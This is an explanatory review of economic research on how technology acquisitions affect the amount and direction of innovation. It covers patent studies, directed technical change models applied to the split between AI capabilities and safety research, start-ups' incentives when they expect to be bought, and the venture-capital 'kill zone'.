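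Most purchases may not involve a close competitor. Strauss and Yang (2026), in *M&A as capability building*, examined 995 purchases by large technology companies between 2000 and 2022, of which 223 included patents. Four of the five buyers mostly acquired technology outside their core areas. This is compatible with Ederer and colleagues' finding that Google already had patents in 89 of the 97 classes where it made a first purchase, because Google held less than 1% of the patents in those classes on average. A large technology company has a few patents in almost every field, so owning some in a start-up's field is weak evidence that the start-up threatens its business.

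### Patenting by the company that was sold

Two studies of a much wider range of buyers found that acquired companies patent less. One of them, *Being acquired and innovation* (Alezra and Berquier, 2024), matched 4,244 acquired companies from all industries with 4,244 independent ones of similar age, sector and recent patenting. Patent output fell by 27.2% after a purchase, or 23.4% after adjusting for companies that closed. Acquired companies were 8.6 percentage points more likely to close and about 10 points more likely to stop patenting.

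The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Average output fell from 1.5 to 1.1 patents in the acquired group and rose from 1.4 to 1.9 in the comparison group, which implies a relative drop of nearly half, much larger than the headline estimate. The researchers found close matches for only about 35% of the acquired companies. The result also may not apply to the largest technology companies, which made only 761 of the 149,301 purchases in the database used to draw the sample.

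A more basic problem is that the buyer can file patents on the acquired team's research under its own name. The acquired company's patent count would then fall even if the team kept working on the same things. Alezra and Berquier acknowledge that more innovation by the buyer could offset the decline.

*Acquisitions and their effect on start-up innovation* (Berger, Calligaris and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), used data on companies in 60 countries from 2001 to 2021. It found that start-ups patented less after being acquired and that the buyer's innovation did not rise correspondingly. Filing the start-up's patents under the buyer's name is therefore less likely to explain the whole decline. The study can't rule this out for the largest buyers, because a few extra patents are hard to detect in a company that files thousands.

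Results also depend on what a study compares. ITIF's *Private Target M&As Heightened Expected Innovation Outcomes Versus Public Targets* (2026) summarises research by Farida and colleagues, who found better patent outcomes when publicly traded companies bought private companies than when they bought other publicly traded ones. Both groups of targets were sold, so the comparison cannot show how either would have done without a deal.

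### Why the studies can disagree

The main studies differ in what they follow and whose activity they count.

| Study | What it follows | What it counts | Result after a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ederer and colleagues | 275 patent classes | Applications by anyone | About 40% higher if more purchases follow, otherwise no significant change |
| Ederer and colleagues | Individual patents | Citations by anyone | 1.13 more a year |
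| De Barsy and Gautier | 541 individual patents | Citations by the buyer | 35% higher on average, fading after 18 months |
| Alezra and Berquier | 4,244 acquired companies | Applications by the acquired company | 27.2% lower |
| Berger and colleagues | Start-ups and their buyers | Patenting by each | Lower at the start-up, no matching rise at the buyer |

A single deal could produce all of these patterns. Suppose a start-up files four patent applications a year in a class that receives 250, and a company that files 2,000 a year buys it. Half the engineers leave. The rest file two a year under the buyer's name, and the start-up files none. News of the deal draws attention to the start-up's old patents, so other companies cite them twice as often. The class grows to 275 applications a year because the field is popular.

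The original team's output halved, but none of four kinds of study would show that. A study of acquired companies would record a fall of 100%, a study of citations a doubling, and a study of patent classes growth of 10%. A study of buyers would probably detect nothing, because the buyer's output rose by only 0.1%.

The rise in citations shows that the technology received more attention, but that attention may not have come from the buyer. A later inventor who cites a patent has drawn on it or had to acknowledge it, and may work for a competitor trying to catch up with the buyer. Only the buyer's own citations are much evidence of its effort to develop the technology. Ederer and colleagues therefore show that technology usually remains influential after a large company buys it, but not that the buyer continued the research.

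If a buyer drops a line of research but other companies take it up, the field as a whole may lose little. Other companies are more likely to take it up when the start-up has published enough for them to continue the work, as a patent requires.

### Work that fades without intent

A buyer can also let research decline without planning to end it. In *Slack Acquisitions* (2026), the law scholar Marco Corradi uses the title term for deals in which the buyer takes in valuable knowledge and then underuses it, delays it or integrates it badly. The work may get stuck between departments or lose out to more urgent projects.

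Corradi's post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog gives several examples of varying severity, including Microsoft's purchase of the phone company Danger and Apple's purchase of the music service Lala. He argues that much of the value of start-ups in digital markets lies in code, methods and unfinished ideas that people could combine in new ways. He wants regulators to ask whether a buyer has a credible plan to fund and develop the technology, not only whether the buyer intends to suppress it.

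Underuse is hard to identify because it means a technology could have achieved more than it did. A buyer that abandons a weak idea after a fair trial would leave much the same record as one that neglects a good idea. Citations by outsiders offer a partial check. If other companies cite a patent more and more while its owner's citations of it slow down, as De Barsy and Gautier found on average, the idea probably still had value.

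A buyer's motive matters to a court but may make little difference to the direction of research. For example, two companies might each buy a start-up with ten researchers working on a new kind of chip. One buyer sells a competing chip, so it closes the project and moves the researchers to its existing product. The other intends to continue the project but keeps borrowing researchers to meet deadlines on its existing products until nobody is left. In both cases, ten researchers have moved from a new design to an established one.

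The buyer's motive still helps predict which research is at risk. A buyer that wants to protect its sales will end projects that compete with its products. Neglect is more likely to affect work that no product team needs soon, whether or not it competes with the buyer's products. A search limited to overlapping projects, like the one in the drug study, would miss most losses from neglect.

*The Effects of Startup Acquisitions on Innovation and Economic Growth* (Roldan-Blanco, Schmitz and Fons-Rosen, 2026) also gives a reason not to concentrate on killer acquisitions. In its model of the economy, banning only those deals brings almost no benefit. The model's best policy is a tax on all start-up purchases that cuts their number by more than half, which raises welfare by the equivalent of a 0.48% increase in consumption. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and cover every effect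 of start-up purchases, so they do not measure how often acquired research fades.

### What patents miss in AI

AI companies often release their research as papers or code, or keep it inside models that they never release. A company may avoid patents because it prefers secrecy, expects little imitation or does not want to pay the fees. If a buyer ended or expanded an unpatented interpretability project, none of these patent studies would show the change.

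Patent classes group inventions by technique rather than by research direction, so a method for making a neural network more capable can fall into the same class as a method for making it safer. A laboratory could move half its staff between capability and safety work without changing the number of patents in the class.

Patent data also arrive late, because the US patent office takes an average of 32 months to grant a patent and the data leave out citations from pending applications. De Barsy and Gautier therefore ended their study period five years before they collected the data. Because they followed each purchase for three years, the latest purchases they could use were from May 2014. A study done in December 2026 under the same rules would stop at the end of 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and could include purchases only up to late 2018.

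De Barsy and Gautier excluded minority investments, licensing deals and joint ventures. Their study would therefore leave out Amazon's investment in Anthropic and Microsoft's deal to license technology and hire staff from Inflection, even if the two laboratories held many patents.

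## How expected profit divides effort between capabilities and safety

A deal can redirect research without ending any project. If it changes the expected profit from each line of research, managers have a reason to reassign their researchers. The economic theory of directed technical change holds that research shifts towards the kind of technology with the higher expected private return. This theory concerns how researchers are divided among whole fields, while the replacement effect helps explain whether an owner will finish a particular project.

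In *Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2001) used the theory to explain why new machines sometimes help skilled workers more than unskilled ones. Economists have since applied the theory to energy, medicine and farming.

### Price and market size

Imagine inventors who can design machines either for skilled workers or for unskilled workers. In the notation of Acemoglu (2024), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, a set of lecture slides, the relative value of the two kinds of invention is:

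V_H / V_L = (p_H / p_L)^(1/β) × (H / L)

- V_H and V_L are the present values of the profits that a new machine for skilled or unskilled workers will earn.
- p_H and p_L are the prices of the goods that each group makes with its machines.
- H and L are the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers.
- β, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of labour, as opposed to machines, in making those goods.

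The first term, the price effect, encourages inventors to develop machines that make expensive goods, and goods tend to be expensive when the workers who make them are scarce. The second term, the market size effect, favours machines that more people can use. The two effects oppose each other because extra skilled workers enlarge the market for the machines they use but also produce more goods, which lowers the price of those goods.

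The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily producers replace one group of workers with the other when relative wages change. Once prices have adjusted, V_H/V_L varies in proportion to (H/L)^((σ−1)/σ), so the market size effect outweighs the price effect if σ is above 1, and the reverse holds if σ is below 1. For example, if the number of skilled workers doubles, the larger market doubles the relative value of inventing for them. If σ is 2, lower prices then reduce that doubled value by 29%, leaving it 41% higher than at the start. If σ is 0.5, lower prices reduce it by 75%, leaving it at half its starting level.

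Research does respond to profit in this way. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) reviews the evidence, including an estimate that a 1% larger market for a type of drug leads to 4% more new non-generic drugs. Another study found that when a naval blockade cut off American cotton during the US Civil War, British inventors patented many new machines for spinning other varieties, such as Indian cotton, but patents for weaving did not jump. A third found that when energy prices rose, innovation shifted toward making air conditioners more energy-efficient, with no significant change in its overall pace.

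### Markups and unpriced harms

Profit can point research in a direction that serves society badly. Acemoglu concentrates on two reasons. A markup is the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit, and high markups attract research even where the benefit to users is no greater. An externality is a cost or benefit to people outside the transaction, which researchers ignore because it doesn't affect their income. For two technologies, 1 and 2, the model gives:

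n_best / n_market = [(μ1/μ2) × (1+μ2)/(1+μ1) × (1−τ2)/(1−τ1)]^(σ/(1−δσ))

Here n is how advanced technology 2 is relative to technology 1. The left side is the value of n that is best for society divided by the value the market produces, so if it is below 1, the market has put too much research into technology 2. For each technology, μ is the markup and τ is the unpriced harm relative to the technology's value. δ is the strength of path dependence, the tendency of past research on a technology to make further research on it easier.

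| Field | Technology 2 and technology 1 | Source of distortion | n_best / n_market | Loss of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Automation and other technology | Workers' losses when they lose jobs (τ2 = 0.07) | 0.79–0.82 | About 1% |
| Health care | Cures and prevention | Markups of 1.70 and 0.46 | 0.43–0.45 | 5–6% of health care consumption |
| Energy | Fossil fuel and clean | Climate damage in the United States (τ2 = 0.13) | 0.44–0.57 | 2–3% |

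A modest harm can produce a large distortion because the exponent magnifies it. In the first energy estimate, the exponent is almost 6, so 0.87 (1 minus the harm of 0.13) becomes 0.44. When Acemoglu counts climate damage worldwide, the best amount of fossil fuel technology falls to almost nothing.

Acemoglu calls the figures suggestive and urges caution. The automation and energy estimates assume equal markups for both technologies. The health care estimate takes its values of σ and δ from research on 279 diseases, because no detailed data separate innovation in prevention from innovation in cures. The figures are better evidence that such distortions can be large than of how large they are.

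### Why past research attracts more of the same

Engineers who improve petrol engines build on a century of work on petrol engines, much of which is no help in designing batteries. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, put this kind of path dependence into a model where scientists choose in each period between clean and dirty energy. A successful scientist improves an existing machine by a fixed percentage, so the same effort achieves more in the sector that is already ahead. The relative profit from the two kinds of research is:

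clean profit / dirty profit = (η_c/η_d) × (p_c/p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c/L_d) × (A_c/A_d)

In each sector, η is a scientist's chance of success, p is the price of the sector's output, L is the number of workers, and A is how advanced the sector's technology was at the end of the previous period. α is the share of machines in production. The price and market size terms work as before, and the last term adds path dependence.

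Suppose scientists are equally likely to succeed in either sector, but clean technology is half as advanced as dirty technology. Let α be one-third and the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy be 2.5. Clean energy is scarcer and therefore more expensive, which doubles the relative profit from clean research. The clean sector employs half as many workers, which halves that relative profit, and the technology gap halves it again. Clean research is then half as profitable as dirty research, so every scientist chooses dirty research and the technology gap widens in the next period.

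A temporary subsidy for clean research can break this pattern by improving clean technology until clean research is eventually more profitable even without help. The longer the economy waits to switch, the more slowly it grows afterward. With the numbers above and progress of 2% per period, an economy that switches when dirty technology is twice as advanced needs about two periods to match the growth that dirty research would have delivered in one. If dirty technology is five times as advanced, the economy needs about five periods.

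The result depends on the two kinds of energy being substitutes. If they were complements, scarcity would raise the price of the less advanced one enough to attract all the research until it caught up. The strength of path dependence also differs between fields. Acemoglu's main estimates of δ are 0.23 or slightly more for automation and between 0.14 and 0.19 for car engines, but between 0 and 0.07 for medical research.

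### Applying the theory to AI

One can apply the theory to AI by treating capabilities and safety as two technologies that compete for the same researchers and computing power. None of the estimates above come from AI, so this can show which conditions matter but not how large the effects are.

In Acemoglu's model, the market neglects safety research because a laboratory cannot charge everyone who benefits from it. A laboratory can charge customers for a model that writes better code, but nobody pays it for preventing an accident that would have hurt people who never used the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure, because many potential harms fall on third parties and companies may have too little reason to pay for research that reduces them.

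Capabilities and safety could be substitutes in some uses and complements in others. Someone who wants draft advertising copy may accept a more capable model in place of a more dependable one. A hospital may have no use for a capable model that it cannot trust, so further progress in capabilities makes safety more valuable to it. If most paying customers resemble the hospital, research should move towards safety whenever safety falls behind, but if most resemble the advertiser, research can keep favouring capabilities even when they are already ahead. Even customers like the hospital encourage only the kinds of safety that they notice and pay for.

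The closest published model is in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026). In it, one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the agency bears the cost. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency can pay for more safety training before the agencies compete for customers.

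The provider doesn't pay for accidents, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because agencies will pay more for a safer model. Each improvement serves all the agencies, so the return on it grows with their number. But the agencies keep part of the gain when they bargain over fees, so the provider may invest less than would maximise the industry's total profit. The agencies generally invest more than would maximise that total, because part of each agency's gain is taken from its rivals.

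Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks. Its companies choose how much to spend on safety but not how to split effort between safety and capabilities, so the model covers the amount of safety work rather than the direction of research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that each decide how fast to advance capabilities. When their capabilities are equal, both pause if those capabilities are not too far above what current safety work can handle, and race otherwise. Safety progresses at a fixed rate whatever the companies do, so this model cannot show how they would divide their researchers either.

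### How a merger can raise or lower safety's return

A merger changes the captured value of safety research, the part of its total benefit that the developer receives as profit. This value might rise partly because the new owner bears more of the harm from an accident. Suppose an accident at any AI company would frighten customers away from all of them, and the companies would lose 100 in total. A company with 20% of the market would lose 20 and ignore the other 80. If it bought a rival of the same size, it would lose 40, so preventing the accident would be worth twice as much to it. A wealthy owner also has more to lose in court than a start-up, which can go bankrupt before it has paid for the damage.

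Merged laboratories can also share findings. A method that one team discovers can protect both companies' models, so the same research brings a larger benefit. The gain is small if the laboratories already published their methods, and a merger adds no financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders who cannot make the company pay.

Independent safety companies might instead capture less value because mergers leave them with fewer customers. A start-up that sells tests for deceptive behaviour could lose a sale each time two laboratories merge. The remaining laboratories may also bargain harder or build their own tests.

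Less competition could weaken another motive, winning customers by being safer than rivals. This motive is strong in Tsoy's model. If the firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), its formulas imply that a firm with four rivals gains 2.3 times as much from its own safety improvements as the whole industry does. With one rival, it gains 1.3 times as much. Yet each firm in a two-firm market would have about 46% more reason to invest in safety than each firm in a five-firm market, because it sells more and so gains more from avoiding accidents.

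Competition can also discourage safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less careful rivals. A merger could ease that pressure. Safety is more likely to win customers, rather than lose them, when they can tell which product is safer and not just which came out first.

### A worked example

The size of these effects matters as much as their number. In this invented example, a year of work on either capabilities or safety creates benefits worth 10, of which developers capture 8 from capabilities and 2 from safety. They divide their effort in proportion to what they capture, so capabilities get four times as much effort as safety.

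| Case | Return on capabilities | Return on safety | Safety's share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| The owner captures more of safety's benefit | 8 | 5 | 38% |
| Buyers of safety tools fall from five to two | 8 | 0.8 | 9% |
| Two buyers remain, each paying 2.5 times as much | 8 | 2 | 20% |

In the second case, the merged company bears more of the harm from accidents and uses its safety findings in more products, so safety's share of effort almost doubles. In the third, an independent supplier does the safety work, and each customer pays it 0.4. When the number of customers drops from five to two, the supplier's earnings fall from 2 to 0.8, and safety's share falls by more than half.

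A supplier's revenue doesn't depend only on the number of buyers. If five laboratories merge into two, each is 2.5 times as large on average and might pay 2.5 times as much for the same tool, which would leave the supplier's revenue unchanged. Revenue falls if the supplier charges a flat fee per customer or if larger customers can force its price down.

In Tsoy's model, how far the provider's return on safety falls depends on whether customers would otherwise do their own safety training. With subscription fees, if the provider's work only replaces training that customers would have paid for themselves, the return falls in proportion to the number of customers, by 60% here. If customers do no safety training of their own, it falls by about 41% at the same moderate level of similarity, because the remaining customers are larger. In the example, the return would then fall from 2 to about 1.2,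 and safety's share would fall to 13% instead of 9%.

The proportional split is also an assumption. In Acemoglu's model, research can respond much more sharply to returns. If effort were proportional to the square of the returns, safety's share would be 6% before the merger, 28% in the second case and 1% in the third. Each change would go in the same direction as under the proportional split but would be larger relative to the starting point.

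The return on capabilities may also rise above 8. A start-up that joins a company with a billion users gains a much larger market for any improvement to its model. If this doubled the return on capabilities to 16 while the return on safety rose from 2 to 3, safety's share would fall to 16%, even though safety research would be more profitable than before the merger.

Theory alone therefore does not settle whether a merger moves research towards safety or away from it. A move towards safety is more likely when accidents would cost the owner heavily and the safety team works inside the company. The opposite is more likely when independent suppliers do the safety work, or when the deal mainly gives the laboratory more customers for capabilities. Path dependence makes these shifts matter more, because even one that lasts only a few years leaves behind tools and trained staff that make one kind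 of research cheaper than the other.

### Safety work that improves products

Some safety work, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, is much easier to sell than the rest, a difference that a two-way split between capabilities and safety hides. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives examples of safety research advancing capabilities and of capabilities research advancing safety. It suggests judging research by whether it improves the balance between the two.

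Suppose the original return of 2 on safety in the worked example consists of 1.5 from work that customers pay for and 0.5 from work that improves no product. If a merger triples the first return to 4.5 and leaves the second unchanged, the total return on safety is 5, and safety's share of effort rises from 20% to 38%, as before. But the share of effort going to safety work that improves no product falls from 5% to less than 4%.

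Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, examined what reasons Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have to pursue each kind of safety research. They considered reputation, regulation and usefulness to the company's products. They identified three areas with few papers and little prospect of stronger incentives:

- "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave so that they can test safety methods on them
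- risks that arise when several AI systems interact
- new kinds of AI system that are safe by design, for example with formal proofs of how they will behave

Together these accounted for 3 of the 80 safety papers that the companies published between January 2022 and July 2024, compared with 31 on improving human feedback. This roughly matches what the profit theory predicts, but the support is weak because companies may keep some safety research secret and the count is more than two years old.

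According to *Safetywashing* (2024), people often treat research as relevant to safety simply because a safety team released it, and companies can present progress in capabilities as progress in safety to improve their image. A merger that makes a reputation for safety more valuable may therefore lead to more research labeled as safety without making AI much safer. The paper recommends reporting how closely scores on new safety tests correlate with general capabilities.

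### Beliefs, rules and outside money

Some researchers choose safety for reasons other than profit. If 15 of a laboratory's 100 researchers will work only on safety and managers assign the other 85 according to returns, a fall in the return on safety from 2 to 0.8 reduces the number of safety researchers from 32 to about 23. That is a drop of about 29%, compared with about 55% (from 20 to 9) when managers assign all 100 by returns. The profit theory therefore overstates the effect of a deal on a laboratory with many researchers committed to safety.

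Delaney and colleagues note that wanting to reduce large-scale risks from AI was an important motive in founding all three laboratories they studied. But they left values out of their analysis because it was unclear which kinds of safety research those values would favour, and because larger sums of money might make the companies more driven by profit.

Beliefs can also pull research away from its most useful direction. Acemoglu points to earlier work arguing that dominant companies and ideas from the 1950s and 1960s pushed AI too far towards automating human tasks. In the model, such a fad is a mistaken estimate of how productive each line of research is. A new owner with different beliefs could therefore redirect a laboratory even if the deal did not change the true returns.

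Regulation can limit how much a merger shifts research. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard has no effect if companies would have met it anyway, and raises safety spending otherwise. If a rule required the laboratory in the worked example to devote at least 15% of its effort to safety, losing buyers would reduce safety's share from 20% to 15%, rather than to 9%. The remaining safety work would probably concentrate on what the rule measures. Tsoy also finds that a very strict standard could make the provider leave the market.

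Outside money can change the returns directly. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) proposes rewards of millions or billions of dollars for breakthroughs in safety, including interpretability. In the worked example, a reward that added 3 to the return on safety would raise safety's share of effort to 38%, the same share as under the most favourable merger. The paper also proposes that laboratories agree to devote a fixed percentage of their profits or research hours to safety. A commitment on hours would keep safety's share steady through a merger if the new owner kept to it.

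Philanthropic or public funding for safety research may add less than the amount granted if it pays for work that a company would have done anyway, because the company can then move its own researchers to capabilities. Similarly, in Tsoy's model, customers spend less on safety when the provider spends more, although the total level of safety does not fall. Grants for the areas that Delaney and colleagues identified are less likely to have this effect, since companies do little work there.

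## Start-ups that expect to be bought

The prospect of being bought can influence a start-up's research long before any deal is agreed, and even if no deal ever happens. *The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions* (Jin, Leccese and Wagman, 2025) cites a 2020 survey in which 58% of US entrepreneurs thought they would probably sell to an established company. Founders who expect to sell have a reason to choose projects that will raise the price. Economists call this effect "innovation for buyout".

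### Choosing between two projects

*How Do Start-up Acquisitions Affect the Direction of Innovation?* (Dijk, Moraga-González and Motchenkova, 2024) provides the clearest model. A start-up divides a fixed research budget between a "rival" project, which would compete with an incumbent's product, and a "non-rival" project in an unrelated market. The incumbent can buy the start-up once the results are known. Because the budget is fixed, the prospect of acquisition can change the direction of the start-up's research but not the amount.

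The example below uses invented profits. If the rival project fails, the start-up can still sell a copy of the incumbent's product.

| Result of the rival project | Start-up earns | Incumbent earns | One owner of both earns | Gain from a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 30 | 30 | 100 | 40 |
| Modest improvement | 50 | 10 | 120 | 60 |
| Large improvement | 150 | 0 | 150 | 0 |

The gain from a sale is the extra profit from ending competition. If δ is the share of it that the start-up wins in bargaining, the start-up's return on the rival project is:

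(profit if it succeeds − profit if it fails) + δ × (gain from a sale after success − gain from a sale after failure)

Suppose the two companies split the gain evenly (δ = 0.5). If success would bring a modest improvement, the return is 20 without a sale and 30 with one. If success would bring a large improvement, a sale lowers the return from 120 to 100. With a large improvement, the start-up would dominate the market on its own, so a sale would add nothing after success. After failure, the incumbent would still pay to remove a competitor.

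Let the non-rival project earn 30 if it succeeds, and let each project have a 50% chance of success with half the researchers and a 67% chance with all of them. Out of 100 researchers, the start-up assigns these numbers to the rival project:

| If the rival project succeeds | No sale allowed | Sale expected after the research | Incumbent owns the start-up from the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest improvement | 40 | 50 | 40 |
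| Large improvement | 83 | 79 | 63 |

In the last column, the incumbent buys the start-up before the research begins, so the replacement effect applies directly. Because the incumbent already earns 100, a large improvement is worth only 50 to it. In this example, owning the start-up shifts far more researchers to a different direction than the prospect of a sale does.

Dijk and colleagues also model companies that compete on quantity and quality. In this version, the prospect of a sale moves research away from the incumbent's market only if the start-up's product would be at least about 1.9 times as good as the incumbent's. Below that threshold, the prospect of a sale moves research towards that market. A product twice as good would drive the incumbent out. If the start-up can also choose its total budget, it spends more when its research moves towards the incumbent's market and less when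 it moves away.

### When consumers gain

A start-up left to itself favours the project from which it can capture more of the benefit. A shift in its research helps consumers if it offsets that bias. Suppose that success with the rival project, a modest improvement, would be worth 60 to consumers, and success in the other market 40. Consumers would do best with 60 researchers on the rival project, so moving from 40 to 50 would help them. If the two values were 20 and 60, the best number would be 23, and the same move would hurt them.

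Consumers also pay more after a sale because competition ends. In the first of these cases, suppose they get a benefit of 80 from competing products if the rival project fails and 140 if it succeeds. With a single owner, they get only 50 and 60. Their expected benefit across both markets then drops from 128 to 75, even though the research mix is better.

Dijk and colleagues identify two situations in which the better mix can outweigh higher prices.

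- Research moves towards the incumbent's market, the improvement is small, and a start-up that failed could not have competed anyway.
- Research moves away from the incumbent's market, the improvement is large, and the other project is worth a great deal to consumers.

The second condition can be hard to meet. In the large-improvement example, suppose consumers get 100 from the new product whoever owns it. If the project fails, they get 80 with competition and 50 without it. The non-rival project would then have to be worth more than about 270 to consumers, nine times what the start-up would earn from it. The model is a sound argument against banning every purchase, but it gives regulators little reason to presume that a particular purchase improves research enough to justify higher prices.

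### When the incumbent responds

An incumbent that expects to buy a rival can also change its own research. In the model in *Start-up acquisitions, strategic R&D, and the entrant's and incumbent's direction of innovation* (Dijk, Moraga-González and Motchenkova, 2025), both companies choose how to divide their research budgets. Under some conditions, the incumbent moves research into the contested market because it expects to profit from controlling that market after the purchase. This lowers the start-up's expected earnings there and gives it a reason to leave that market.

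*Start-up Acquisitions and the Entrant's and Incumbent's Innovation Portfolios*, an earlier version of the paper, finds that when the start-up's bargaining power is below a threshold, the incumbent's extra research discourages it from competing more than the prospect of a sale encourages it. The example shows why there is a threshold. Suppose the incumbent's extra research cuts the start-up's return on a modest improvement by a quarter. If the start-up gets half the gain from a sale, its return is 22.5, above the 20 it would earn if sales were banned, so it assigns 43 researchers to the rival project instead of 40. If it gets only a fifth, its return is 18 and it assigns 37. The two effects cancel out when it gets a third.

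A start-up with little bargaining power might therefore avoid the incumbent's market even though the incumbent would be willing to buy the start-up. Someone who saw only that the start-up had avoided the market could wrongly conclude that buyers weren't interested.

### The case for allowing purchases

*Killer Acquisitions and Beyond* (Letina, Schmutzler and Seibel, 2024) makes the strongest theoretical case against a ban. In its model, there are many possible approaches to one innovation, but only one will work. Nobody knows which, and some cost more to try than others. The start-up and the incumbent each decide which approaches to fund. If both fund the one that works, each has an equal chance of getting the patent.

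In this model, a ban on acquisitions never raises the probability of innovation and often lowers it. A start-up that cannot sell earns less from success, so it stops funding the most expensive approaches. The incumbent has more reason to copy the start-up's approaches because it can no longer buy the result, but copying does not add to the variety of approaches tried. The ban does not change the incumbent's incentive to try approaches the start-up ignores, because the start-up would have nothing to sell in those cases.

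For example, given 100 equally promising approaches, the start-up would fund the 60 cheapest if it could sell itself and the 50 cheapest if it couldn't.

| Most expensive approach the incumbent would fund alone | Approaches tried if sales are allowed | Approaches tried under a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 50 |
| 55 | 60 | 55 |
| 70 | 70 | 70 |

The ban has no effect in the last row because the incumbent explores further than the start-up under either policy. For this to happen, a modest innovation must add at least as much to the incumbent's monopoly profit as the start-up could earn by competing. The cost of bringing the product to market, the start-up's bargaining power and the chance of a breakthrough must also be low enough. A ban then preserves competition without reducing innovation.

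Killer acquisitions never meet these conditions. An incumbent gains nothing from discovering a modest innovation it would shelve, so the start-up explores further, partly depending on the sale price it expects. The prospect of such a sale may therefore support some of the most adventurous research. In an earlier version of the paper, Letina, Schmutzler and Seibel (2020) concluded for this reason that banning killer acquisitions strictly reduces the variety of projects.

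A wider search is of limited use if the buyer shelves the results, so it does not make killer acquisitions desirable. Letina and colleagues expect the benefits of competition to outweigh the loss of innovation where start-ups have little bargaining power and the incumbent would still earn high profits under competition. They also find that making stock-market listings more profitable for start-ups, for example by lowering taxes, encourages innovation, while taxing acquisitions is likely to reduce it.

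The result depends on uncertainty about which approach will work. In a simpler model where companies choose only how much to spend, Letina and colleagues calculate an 11.75% chance of innovation if sales to incumbents are banned. If sales are allowed, the chance is about 14.6% when the start-up receives the whole gain from a sale, but 11.62% when the incumbent does. A ban can therefore slightly increase innovation when start-ups have little bargaining power.

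### The kill zone

Venture capitalists describe a "kill zone" around the largest internet platforms, where new companies are not worth funding. *Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2020) explains how a platform's acquisitions could create one even if the platform does nothing else to harm its rivals.

A new platform needs apps to attract customers, and designers have to pay to adapt their apps to it. Suppose adapting an app costs 30 and earns the designer 10 for each year the platform stays independent. A designer who expects five years of independence will adapt, but one who expects an incumbent to buy the platform after two years will wait, because the buyer will make every app work on the merged platform anyway. When designers wait, the new platform has fewer apps, attracts fewer customers and is worth less on its own. If only one large company is bidding, the price depends mainly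 on that lower value, so investors have less reason to fund the platform.

The argument requires that customers value a platform more when others use it and that they face switching costs. Kamepalli and colleagues also show that a ban makes entry more likely only if the incumbent buyer's bargaining power exceeds a certain level. Their conclusion is therefore compatible with that of Letina and colleagues, whose model has no early adopters to deter.

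To test the idea, Kamepalli and colleagues examined nine software companies that Google and Facebook bought for more than $500 million each, including YouTube, Instagram and WhatsApp. They compared venture investment in similar companies over the three years before and after each purchase, relative to early investment in all software companies. In the abstract of a later version, they write that the changes suggest the kill zone is "more than a mere theoretical possibility". But nine deals is a small sample, and adjusting for the whole software industry does not account for the life cycle of each field. Investors may leave a field after a famous sale because its best opportunity has gone.

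*Killers on the Road of Emerging Start-ups* (Koski, Kässi and Braesemann, 2026) provides broader support. It examined 742 product markets in the United States and Europe between 2003 and 2021, and found that after large US technology companies bought start-ups in a market, fewer companies entered it and venture funding declined.

Jin and colleagues found the opposite. They matched 2,023 US start-ups that other companies bought between 2014 and 2016 with similar start-ups that remained independent, and used business descriptions to identify each company's close neighbours. After a purchase, average venture investment in the neighbouring companies tripled relative to the comparison group, and the probability that a new start-up there raised money rose by almost 7%. The researchers suggest that investors take a purchase as a sign that a field is promising.

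They found no significant difference when the buyer was Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple or Microsoft, but this is weak evidence about those five because the sample probably contains only about 29 of their deals. That estimate is based on the same researchers' related work, in which they found that the five made 1.42% of technology acquisitions between 2010 and 2020. Matching start-ups by age and funding may also not account for how promising their fields were, which matters because buyers tend to choose growing fields. Two of the three researchers disclose consulting work for companies in the study, and one of them spent a year working at Amazon.

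The studies define markets differently and cover different buyers, so they do not directly contradict each other. Purchases in general could attract investment while some purchases by dominant platforms deter it. According to Jin and colleagues, Eisfeld's (2022) model of business software, which includes both effects, implies that banning start-up purchases would reduce entry by 8–20%. This suggests that, at least in business software, the prospect of a sale attracts more start-ups than acquisitions deter.

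### Evidence on what start-ups choose to work on

Studies of venture funding measure how much money enters a field, while patents give more detail about what researchers do with it. Warg (2022) used patent text to measure the direction of start-ups' innovations and found that start-ups innovate more in directions with many acquisitions. When the local supply of venture capital rose for unrelated reasons, their innovations became more independent of potential buyers' assets. The second result is more persuasive because extra local capital makes a sale less necessary without making the field more attractive, whereas the first could arise if buyers and start-ups were both drawn to a popular field.

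In work summarised by the UCLA Anderson Review, Wang (2018) found that start-ups' patents overlap more with potential buyers' patents in monopolistic markets than in competitive ones. Wang suggests that start-ups developing niche technology for an industry giant probably make fewer breakthroughs as a result.

Competition between buyers can also affect a technology's design. In the model in *Gaming the Giants*, by Bedre Defolie, Biglaiser and Jullien, a start-up with two potential buyers designs its innovation to make them more evenly matched, so that they bid more aggressively.

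### How far this applies to AI

There is very little direct evidence about AI start-ups. The three studies of venture funding cover only acquisitions made before the release of ChatGPT, and none examines AI separately. So they cannot show whether founders now choose research to please a particular laboratory, or whether investors avoid start-ups whose work is close to that of the large laboratories.

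AI acquisitions have risen since 2020, which gives founders more reason to expect a sale, but the rise does not show what they would have built otherwise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo dominated venture funding in February 2026. This could be because investors had given up on their rivals, or because large models and driverless cars cost far more to develop than most start-ups' products. Funding for small competitors could even have grown that month.

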